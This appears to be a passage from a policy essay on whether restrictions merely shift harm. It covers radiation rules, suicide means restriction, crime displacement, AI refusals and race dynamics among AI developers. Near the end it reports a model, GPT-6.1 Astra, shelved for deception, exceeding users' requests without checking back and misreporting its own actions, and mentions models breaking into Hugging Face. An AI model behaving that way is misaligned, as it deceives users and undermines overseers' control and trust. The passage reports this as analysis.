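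Scaling the estimate up to the whole country is uncertain, because homes, incomes and winters differ outside the big cities. Fuel prices and a weaker yen also raised electricity bills after 2012, and may have raised them most in regions that burned the most fuel. The government was urging people to save electricity at the same time, and *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that these campaigns increased deaths on very hot days as people used less air conditioning. On the other hand, Neidell and colleagues did not count deaths from the extra air pollution, which was the main harm in the German study.

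### A shutdown is different from a strict rule

Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power was a political choice about which risks the country would accept, and did not follow from a worst-case bound. The government's own Reactor Safety Commission had just reported that German plants were better protected against floods and power loss than Fukushima.

A shutdown makes everyone switch, so in the formula *s* is 1 and total harm rises whenever *c* is greater than *a*. The German study is therefore good evidence of how harmful the alternative was. It provides no evidence of how much nuclear output a stricter radiation rule would displace, which we would still need to know to assess loose bounds.

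Japan's case is closer to a safeguard. Reactors could restart if they met new safety standards, and the first did so in 2015. The old standards had failed to prevent a major accident, so the delay in restarting reactors was partly due to correcting a bound that had been too low.

### What makes reactors expensive

Safety rules are only one reason new reactors can be too expensive to build. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined five decades of American data. "Soft" costs such as supervising workers accounted for more than half of the increase in construction costs from 1976 to 1987. The cost of containment buildings, the thick shells around reactors, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that. Workers at recent sites were also far less productive than the industry had expected.

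Slow construction increases interest costs. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion in equal yearly amounts at 7 percent. If construction takes five years, it owes $11.5 billion by the end, and if it takes ten, it owes $13.8 billion. The extra $2.3 billion is interest, but the delay could be due to a regulator changing the design halfway through or a contractor pouring the concrete badly. Accounts that list interest separately therefore don't show how much of the total is due to safety rules.

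### The US review of radiation limits

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the linear model and ALARA. According to Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, the order said that both "lack sound scientific basis" and require plants to protect against radiation below natural levels. But under the linear model, an extra dose adds the same risk however much radiation a person already receives, which weakens the comparison with natural levels.

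The NRC published its proposal in July 2026. It kept the linear model, because no alternative has enough scientific support. It also rejected limits based on a supposedly harmless dose, citing a 2020 analysis that any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 1 rem. But it proposed removing ALARA from its regulations. The main changes are:

| | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Public limit | 100 millirem a year | Same, with higher limits case by case |
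| Worker limit | 5 rem a year | Same, with extensions under multiyear limits |
| Below the limits | As low as reasonably achievable | Set measures that increase with the dose |
| Emissions standard | 10 millirem a year | 25 millirem a year |

Workers who could receive more than 0.1 rem a year need training, and employers must monitor the doses of those who could receive more than 0.5 rem. According to Zhang, companies could decline further measures by showing that these would cost more than a reasonable threshold, such as $5,200 per person-rem.

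Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told McDermott that the NRC should improve ALARA instead of eliminating it, because it already allows trade-offs. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, had expected the agency to clarify what "reasonable" means. The NRC says in its proposal that a clarification would not last. Both sides accept that costs should be weighed, so they disagree mainly about whether operators will keep doses low if the law doesn't require it.

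Dropping ALARA matters most for workers. By the usual estimate, someone who received 5 rem every year for 40 years would have about a 10 percent chance of dying from cancer caused by the radiation. Under ALARA, average doses have been far below the 5 rem limit. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends an average of no more than 2 rem a year, and Higley thinks the United States may need to match that if it drops ALARA. The emissions change matters less, because the hypothetical person at the property line could get an extra 15 millirem a year, which adds about a 1 in 130,000 risk of dying from cancer.

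The NRC argues that ALARA, when misapplied, "may very well contribute to more societal harm" than the radiation, by discouraging nuclear power. Its own cost figures give this displacement argument little support. In its draft analysis, the NRC estimates that changing the rule would save the industry about $9.5 million a year. American reactors generate about 780 million megawatt-hours a year, so even if they received all the savings, they would save about one cent per megawatt-hour, far too little to make anyone choose nuclear power over gas. The NRC could not quantify every benefit, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, expects the change to help companies designing new, smaller reactors more than existing plants. Nobody has estimated how many of those reactors would go unbuilt under the present rule.

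The president's order required final rules by November 23, 2026, and in March the NRC said it was on schedule, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). Public comments on the radiation rule closed on August 31. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), updated on September 1, gives February 17, 2027, as the expected date for the final rule. The Energy Department has already dropped ALARA for the reactors it oversees, without asking for public comment.

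## Suicide prevention measures that people did not work around

In several countries where a common means of suicide became less deadly or harder to reach, many people did not switch to another one, and total suicides fell. Switching might have seemed at least as likely here as among people who misused the original OxyContin, many of whom moved to heroin after it disappeared. The fall in suicides is the strongest evidence against assuming that a restriction only moves harm elsewhere.

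### Britain's change of domestic gas

British homes used to burn coal gas, which contained poisonous carbon monoxide. During the 1960s and early 1970s, suppliers changed how they made gas and then switched to natural gas, which eliminated the carbon monoxide. Households cooked and heated as before, so the change blocked no legitimate use.

*The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71* (Kreitman, 1976) found that gas suicides fell in step with the carbon monoxide content of the gas, among men and women of all ages. Kreitman concluded that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary agencies could have produced this pattern. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reports his figures for England and Wales, which show that gas suicides fell by 85 percent and all suicides by 33 percent between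 1962–63 and 1970–71.

Suicides by other means rose, but how much of the fall they offset depends on the years compared. The counts below, also for England and Wales, come from Clark and Mayhew's *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (1988) and Lester's *Controlling Crime Facilitators*.

| Year | Gas suicides | Other suicides |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 2,637 | 2,661 |
| 1963 | About 2,290 | About 3,430 |
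| 1975 | Almost none | About 3,690 |
| 1977 | 8 | 3,936 |

The rise in suicides by other methods offset about 12 percent of the fall in gas suicides from 1963 to 1975, and 48 percent from 1958 to 1977. The higher figure probably exaggerates switching, because most of the rise came before 1963. From 1958 to 1963, suicides by other methods rose by about 770, while gas suicides fell by only about 350.

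Unemployment could explain some of the increase. In *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, Kreitman and Platt found a correlation of 0.88 between unemployment and suicides by other means from 1955 to 1980. But two series that both rise over 25 years will often correlate, so this is weak evidence of causation.

Some groups switched methods more than others. *Method availability and the prevention of suicide* (Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, 2000) found that a rise in fatal drug overdoses partly offset the fall in suicides among women and younger men. Among older men, overdose deaths rose only modestly.

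The opposite had happened earlier in the century, as gas suicides became common. According to *Suicide epidemics*, the gas suicide rate among men in England and Wales rose by 7.4 per 100,000 between 1919 and 1935, while the rate for all other means fell by 0.9, so at most about an eighth of the new gas suicides seem to have replaced suicides by other means. The Depression may have pushed up the total, but it doesn't explain why nearly all the increase was in gas suicides.

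### Results in other countries

Total suicides did not fall everywhere after domestic gas became safer. Lim and colleagues reviewed 62 studies of restrictions on poisons in 26 countries. The first column of figures below, calculated from their rates, helps explain why the results differed.

| Place and period | Gas share of suicides at the start | Gas suicides | All suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland, 1962–1975 | 46% | −95% | −10% |
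| England and Wales, 1962–63 to 1970–71 | 43% | −85% | −33% |
| Netherlands, 1962–1973 | 21% | −97% | +31% |
| Switzerland, 1954–1965 | 16% | −52% | −18% |
| West Germany, 1963–1976 | 12% | −97% | +12% |
| Belgium, 1968–72 to 1978–81 | 4% | −87% | +34% |

In Belgium, gas accounted for so few suicides that switching to other means could not have raised the total by a third. In the Netherlands, suicides by other means rose by two and a half times as much as gas suicides fell, so something besides switching must have contributed to the rise. Clarke and Mayhew argued that rising suicide rates hid the benefit of safer gas in Scotland and the Netherlands. But Lester found signs of switching in the Dutch data, and he thought American men might have switched to another means that was becoming more available.

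Bans on highly toxic pesticides provide more recent evidence. Sri Lanka banned several between 2008 and 2011. From 2011 to 2015, pesticide suicides fell by 51 percent and all suicides by 21 percent, with no clear change in suicides by other means. Lim and colleagues found bans more effective than rules that let licensed users keep buying the product.

### Barriers at high-risk sites

A fence or net at a bridge blocks one place and leaves others open, so it is a harder test of whether people go elsewhere. A 2015 meta-analysis by Pirkis and others covered 18 studies of such sites. Its results appear in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025), a review of 20 earlier reviews. Restricting access reduced suicides at a site by about 93 percent. The simple average across all the studies fell less, from 5.8 to 2.4 suicides a year, partly because some sites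 had only other measures, such as helpline signs.

An earlier analysis by Pirkis and others, from 2013, had found some displacement. Suicides fell by 86 percent at the protected sites, but suicides by the same means rose by 44 percent at sites nearby. Too, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides*, repeated the test with more studies. Where authorities restricted access and did nothing else, they found these changes:

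| Suicides | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| At the protected site | −91% | −96% to −79% |
| At nearby sites of the same type | −1% | −28% to +38% |
| At more distant sites of the same type | −1% | −24% to +29% |
| At sites of a different or unspecified type | +19% | −10% to +58% |
| By the same means, anywhere in the area | −23% | −35% to −8% |
| By any means | −3% | −17% to +14% |

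The 2013 result depended mainly on one study in Toronto. The same researchers later followed the city for longer and found no change at other sites.

The fall in suicides by the same means suggests that few people went to another site, although the wide intervals don't rule out some displacement. Before the barriers, there were about 5 suicides a year at each protected site and 21 a year by the same means in each area. A 91 percent fall at the site means about 4.5 fewer deaths a year, and a 23 percent fall in the area, which comes from a different set of studies, means about 4.8 fewer.

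The analysis can't show whether people turned to other means. Well-known sites account for about 1 percent of suicides in Australia, so even if barriers prevented all of those deaths and nobody switched to other means, the national total would fall by only 1 percent. An estimate that could be off by 15 points in either direction would not detect so small a drop. The evidence also comes from few places, as Steeg and colleagues found that ten reviews of barriers had drawn on the same 22 studies, all from high-income countries.

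### Smaller packs of paracetamol

In September 1998, the UK limited packs of the painkiller paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops. Of the three measures, this one is most like a safeguard with a loose bound, because it restricts every buyer although nearly all of them only want to treat pain. But it inconveniences them very little, since someone who needs more can make another trip.

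In 2013, Hawton and others estimated the law's long-term effect on deaths in England and Wales. They projected the trend from 1993 to September 1998 forward and compared it with actual deaths up to the end of 2009. There were 17 fewer suicides and deaths of undetermined intent per quarter than projected, a reduction of 43 percent, or 765 deaths in all. Assuming that deaths would have stayed level without the law instead of continuing to rise, the reduction was 36 percent. *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research* (Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith, 2013) describes the study in full.

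In *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007) had already questioned whether the law was the cause. Using data up to 2004, they also found a sudden drop in paracetamol deaths, but deaths involving aspirin and antidepressants fell in a similar way. Buckley and Gunnell (2007) replied in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* that the law had also limited aspirin packs and that doctors were prescribing safer antidepressants. They thought the effect was probably real but much smaller than hoped, partly because shops did not always follow the guidance on selling several packs at once.

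The later data support a modest effect. Paracetamol deaths fell by 43 percent after 1998, and deaths from other drugs fell by 25 percent. If paracetamol deaths would have fallen by 25 percent anyway, smaller packs could explain a further reduction of about a quarter. Hawton and others formally adjusted for deaths from other drugs, and their estimate barely changed. But the sudden drop disappeared when they dated the change to January 1998, when manufacturers began to alter the packaging, and earlier studies in Scotland found no effect on deaths.

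Smaller packs did not make overdoses less common. At the Oxford hospital studied, non-fatal paracetamol overdoses averaged 567 a year before the law and 602 after it. But people took fewer tablets per overdose, so the law seems to have made overdoses less deadly. In the break-even formula, that means a lower *b*, the harm per use among people who stay with the product.

Gunnell and colleagues could not measure how many people turned to other means, although total suicides were falling. They did examine critics' concern that ordinary buyers would switch to anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can cause stomach bleeding. Prescriptions for these drugs grew no faster than those for other painkillers, and hospital admissions for bleeding did not rise, though a gradual increase in the use of ulcer medicines may have hidden some harm.

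Many paracetamol poisonings still occur despite pack limits. *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses* (2025) reports about 5,800 Scottish hospital admissions a year for paracetamol poisoning. In Australia, *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes* (2026) supports the government's decision to reduce pack sizes, because smaller packs limit the dose in an impulsive overdose. It also finds that many patients poisoned themselves again, which pack limits are unlikely to prevent, and recommends better care after the first episode.

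### Why many people did not switch

Suicidal crises are usually short. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* explains that a restriction can delay an attempt until the most dangerous period has passed, and that a crisis someone survives with help often does not return. Many people also have a particular means in mind. Too and colleagues cite an Australian study in which more than 70 percent of those who died at well-known sites lived over 5 kilometers away. They apparently chose the site for its reputation or personal meaning and did not treat a bridge closer to home as a substitute.

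Other people still attempt suicide, but by a means they are more likely to survive. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* reports that suicides in Samoa rose and fell with the availability of one weedkiller, but the number of attempts did not.

Suppose 100 people in a crisis would attempt suicide by a method that kills half of those who use it. Restricting that method leads 40 of them to make no attempt and the other 60 to switch to a method that kills one in five. Deaths fall from 50 to 12. Even if all 100 had switched, 20 would have died.

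Restricting one method of suicide can fail to reduce total suicides when a similar method is available and about as deadly. Amos, Appleby and Kiernan (2001), in *Changes in rates of suicide by car exhaust asphyxiation*, studied England and Wales from 1987 to 1998, when catalytic converters made exhaust less toxic. Suicides by this method fell in every age group, and so did the national total. Among young people, however, suicides by another method increased and their total did not change.

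### Displacement of crime

Criminologists became interested in domestic gas because of a dispute over situational crime prevention, which makes a particular crime harder to commit, for example with better locks or lighting. Critics objected that offenders would go elsewhere. Clarke and Mayhew reasoned that if removing an opportunity can prevent even suicide, which people think of as deeply motivated, it should also prevent many crimes.

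Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, tested the objection directly. They examined 102 evaluations of such measures, which had looked for side effects 574 times. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of these observations. In 27 percent, crime also fell where the measure did not apply, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives the results by type:

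| What offenders could change | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Place | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 33% | 24% |
| Tactics | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 36% | 16% |

Benefits spread to nearby places more often than crime moved there, perhaps because offenders didn't know where the protected area ended. For the other four types, displacement was more common than diffusion, though only 31 observations concerned time.

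These percentages are the shares of results that two reviewers recorded as "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, not the shares of crimes that moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains this method and recommends using the numbers only as a general guide. Chance alone would make nearby crime rise about as often as fall, so the similar totals of 26 and 27 percent don't prove that either effect was common, but they do count against the belief that displacement is inevitable. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of larger areas, also found that displacement was uncommon.

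### When inconvenience is enough

A restriction can prevent harm just by being inconvenient when the intention is brief and the substitutes are harder to reach or less dangerous. It fails when the demand lasts and a close substitute is easy to get, as it did for people addicted to OxyContin who could buy heroin. A regulator should therefore ask how long people will keep wanting the product, how much effort the nearest substitute takes, and how dangerous that substitute is.

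None of these studies concerns AI, so applying them to AI misuse is an inference. The idea that intent is brief best fits casual misusers, such as someone who is angry with a former partner and asks a chatbot for help harassing them. If the anger passes, a refusal may be enough to prevent the harassment. But trying again or opening another chatbot takes much less effort than traveling to another bridge, and many of the users in Kireyev's chat logs did try again. Refusals would probably stop more casual misusers if all the popular chatbots refused the same requests, because getting help would then require finding and setting up an unrestricted model.

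Determined misusers, such as a criminal group planning a theft over several weeks, have a lasting demand for help. Such a group has time to try several products, and modified open-weight models are easy to find, so inconvenience alone is unlikely to stop it. A safeguard on the best commercial model could still reduce the harm if the group has to use a much less capable one, just as people in a suicidal crisis more often survive when they cannot get the most lethal means.

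## AI developers that hold back while rivals go on

The argument about users who switch products resembles one that AI developers make about themselves. They say that if a careful developer delays or withholds a model because of what it might do in the worst case, customers, researchers and political influence will pass to less careful rivals. The developer would then protect only its own record, and the world might end up less safe.

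### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if customers leave when a model is late, the rivals they go to are less careful, the developer loses influence it would have used to make AI safer, and its rivals carry on at the same pace whatever the developer does.

There is little evidence that customers leave over a short delay. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, the open-weight share on Vercel's gateway hardly moved, although the model was too new for this to be a strong test. Customers who already have a good model from the same developer can keep using it.

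Whether the rival is less careful depends on who leaves. A bank that moves from OpenAI to Anthropic probably faces about the same risk, while a criminal who moves to a modified open-weight model avoids most refusals. The claim that users leave for less careful rivals can therefore hold for wrongdoers but not for ordinary customers, who bring in nearly all the revenue.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could no longer carry out safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. So far, no pause has been long enough to test this forecast.

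*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence from a game on how rivals respond. Participants chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Their choices depended on what the opponent had done before, so a developer that holds back may sometimes lead its rivals to do the same. But players who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. A careful developer that loses its lead might therefore become less careful, which the argument usually leaves out.

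### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

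A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its precautions by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it is now ε more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

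s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams, more enmity, or a technology in which capability counts for less all reduce precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everybody's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
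|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because teams can tell when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak will cut precautions to compensate. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes precautions only in proportion to its lead. With a lead of Δ, it chooses a precaution level of s = Δ/e, which is very low when a rival is close behind.

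Adding rivals can lower the chance of disaster. When each team knows only its own capability, with enmity at 0.5 and μ at 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

The race is also bad for the teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and gives a formula for each team's expected payoff, which is 0.25 with two teams and full enmity. If both took complete precautions, each could expect 0.5, but neither can achieve this alone, because a team that takes complete precautions makes it easier for the other to overtake it.

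This kind of model, which people often cite in support of staying in the race, supports it less than they suppose. Under full enmity with no information, the chance of disaster falls from 67 to 50 percent if one of three teams drops out. All the teams in the model are alike, so one that stays in cuts its precautions as much as the others do. The case for staying therefore depends on the careful developer really being different from its rivals.

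Suppose a third team insists on complete safety while the other two take half precautions. With μ = 1, the careful team wins only about 4 percent of the time, and its presence lowers the chance of disaster from 50 to about 48 percent. To win more often, it would have to give up some of the precautions that made its victory desirable. Staying in the race helps much more if the careful team has a large advantage in capability or can change how the others behave.

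In this very simple model, teams choose their precautions once, and one winner takes everything. Other models change these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers take many steps toward the goal, and taking precautions lowers their payoff and slows them down. Only developers who ignore safety bear the risk, so each has a selfish reason to be careful. That reason is much weaker when a disaster harms everyone.

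The finding about information may not hold under repeated play either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. Racing can continue indefinitely when the risk is low but not when it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace. In repeated play, each firm needs to see whether the other is keeping to their agreement. Secrecy might therefore reduce risk-taking in a single contest but prevent the agreement that would end the race.

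### When better safety research is offset by speed

Trager, Emery-Xu and colleagues studied how developers in a race can offset advances in safety research by moving faster, in *Strategic Implications of AI Safety Research* (2021). This is risk compensation, as in Peltzman's work on cars, with AI developers in place of drivers.

Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how it could happen. Take two teams with full enmity, no information and μ = 1, so that both choose half precautions and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Then consider two inventions:

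| Invention | Precautions chosen | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 50% |
| Precautions slow a team down by a fifth less | 0.625 | 37.5% |
| Every level of precaution is a fifth less dangerous | 0.25 | 60% |

The first invention makes precautions easier to take, so teams take more of them. The second reduces the danger added by skipping precautions, so both teams cut them until the chance of disaster is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 percent. In this example, an invention of the second kind has to remove more than half the danger before the total risk falls below its starting level, and by then the teams take no precautions at all.

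A safety technique can both reduce risk and speed up development. Better monitoring, for example, might let a developer catch a dangerous model early, but it might also give managers the confidence to train the next one sooner. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, extends this research to the price of computing power and subsidies for safety.

### How company policies treat rivals

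OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out which abilities make a model dangerous and what safeguards they require. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". The conditions are that OpenAI first confirms that the risks have really changed, acknowledges the adjustment publicly, judges that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks.

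The condition about overall risk tests for the right thing, since it covers more than OpenAI's own product. But OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met, and staying more protective than a careless rival doesn't require much. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023.

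GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026, Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reports.

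In the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic makes three commitments that depend on what competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all its researchers or greatly speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead |
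| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better measure at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out the case where a careless rival is close behind, which is where the danger is highest in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it does not promise to.

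The policy does make it harder for Anthropic to use the argument about rivals quietly. If Anthropic judges that industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because others would anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs, explain the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this reasoning is a major factor, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

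Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It presented some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do much less good when only one developer adopts them, and made its own adoption of them depend partly on what other developers do.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor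 on two evaluations, one about staying within authorized limits and one about reporting its own actions.

OpenAI withheld the successor to GPT-6 Astra because it had measured the model's behavior and found it worse than that of the model already on sale, not because of a loose bound. By contrast, it had released GPT-6 Astra despite judging, in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, that the model met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI released it that same month with stronger safeguards.

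Customers waited at most about two months for an improved model. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that OpenAI expected the new model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. GPT-6 Astra remained available, along with the Sol and Luna models launched the week before, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anyone who stayed with GPT-6 Astra had a model that behaved better on both of the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

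It is much harder to say who gained, because no published count shows how many customers moved or where they went. OpenAI's rivals had a month or two to win customers who wanted more independent agents. GPT-6 Luna was among the ten most used models on OpenRouter in early December, so OpenAI kept many users there, but we can't tell from that ranking what the customers who would have paid for GPT-6.1 did instead.

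Safety work also slowed OpenAI before the cancellation, though far less than ceasing to compete would have. Constantin reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company paused about two weeks of training and began to monitor its most capable training runs, which takes about 20 percent more computing power. A company with a fixed supply of chips would have to give up a sixth of its other work to free up that computing power.

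The case is evidence against the idea that any delay lets careless rivals take the lead. It does not show what would happen if a company paused for a year, or if a smaller company paused with no other leading model to sell.

### Who makes the argument

A developer that says it must keep going for the sake of safety also earns money by continuing. This is a reason to ask for more evidence than the company's own judgment, though it doesn't make the argument false.

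A company keeps the profit from a release but bears only part of the loss from a disaster. Suppose a release would earn a company $50 billion and carries a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs the world $50 trillion. The expected loss to the world is $500 billion. If the company is worth $1 trillion and would be wiped out, its own expected loss is $10 billion, so its expected net gain is $40 billion. Because of this mismatch, even a developer with no rivals would take too much risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates this effect from the effects of competition and impatience.

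One way to check a developer's sincerity is to see whether it supports rules for everyone. If its only objection to holding back is that rivals won't, a rule that binds the rivals removes that objection. OpenAI has moved toward supporting such rules. In July 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an international forum to set standards (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for "pacing the frontier" through joint action by developers and government measures. On the day the company confirmed shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

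Proposals require little of a company until a government adopts them. OpenAI also wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, that competition "drives progress" and helps prevent concentration of power. The case for the proposals and the case for competition can both be right, but a company that accepts both can choose whichever suits its next release.

### Each release moves the baseline

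Developers usually compare a new model's danger with that of models already available. If each release is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than those models, the danger can grow without limit. Suppose the most helpful model on the market gives a wrongdoer 10 units of uplift, and every developer considers it acceptable to exceed the current maximum by a tenth. After ten such releases the uplift is about 26 units, although no single release added more than 2.4.

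The same reasoning fails when developers act at the same time. If two companies offer equally dangerous models, each can truthfully claim that its marginal risk is zero, because wrongdoers would use the other model if it withdrew its own. But the companies are together responsible for all of the risk their models create, and withdrawing both models would greatly reduce it.

When risk is measured against a fixed baseline, rivals' later releases don't make a model look safer. In its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic asks whether a team could use the model to do what would otherwise require a world-leading specialist. Its example of "otherwise" is a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to what others offer.

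A fixed baseline is right for measuring how much danger the industry has created, but it can mislead a developer about the effect of its next decision. If an open-weight model already gives the same help, withholding another model will not take that help away. A developer therefore needs the fixed baseline to argue for regulation, but to decide on a release it needs a current baseline that includes the models already available.

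### Restraint that binds rivals later

Holding back can also change what rivals do, because voluntary promises can lead to legal requirements. GovAI notes that the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI has since published an explanation of how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements.

A decision to delay should account for the chance that the delay leads to a rule that prevents harm. Suppose a delay causes 100 extra harms because customers go to a worse product, but has a 5 percent chance of leading to a rule that prevents 5,000. The delay is worth making because it prevents 250 harms on average, more than the 100 it causes. If the chance is only 1 percent, the delay prevents 50 on average and isn't worth making.

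Nobody knows the real chance, and lawmakers might have acted without the companies' example. California's law is mainly about transparency, so it does not by itself force a rival to withhold a dangerous model. A company's example can also make rivals less cautious. GovAI worries that other developers will use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they do, the argument that rivals will not hold back will have contributed to their decision not to.

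### A small chance of a very large loss

Most of the harms in the break-even formula happen often enough to count, but catastrophes are too rare for that, and one can outweigh all the other harms. In the original example, *a* = 10, *b* = 8 and *c* = 50, measured here in deaths per million uses. When a developer withholds a model, *b* is the harm from its older model, and *s* is the share of users who switch to a rival instead of staying with the older model. The break-even value of *s* is 4.8 percent.

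Suppose there are a billion uses a year, and a wrongdoer with enough help could kill 10 million people. If withholding the model lowers the yearly chance of this by 1 in 1,000, it prevents 10,000 deaths a year on average, or 10 per million uses. That last figure is the *d* in the formula for side benefits, (a − b + d)/(c − b).

| Fall in the yearly chance of catastrophe | Deaths prevented per million uses (*d*) | Break-even share |
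|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 7.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 28.6% |
| 1 in 250 | 40 | 100% |

In the last row, withholding the model would be worthwhile even if nearly every user moved to a product five times as dangerous.

The calculation should use the fall in the chance of catastrophe for the whole world, which depends on how much uplift the new model adds beyond what rivals already offer. Suppose the new model would create a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. If no rival offers similar help, withholding the model removes the whole chance, and the break-even share is 28.6 percent. If the best rival model already creates a chance of 9 in 10,000, withholding removes only 1 in 10,000, and the break-even share is 7.1 percent. If the rival's model is just as helpful, withholding removes none of the chance, so the catastrophe doesn't affect the calculation, however severe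 it would be.

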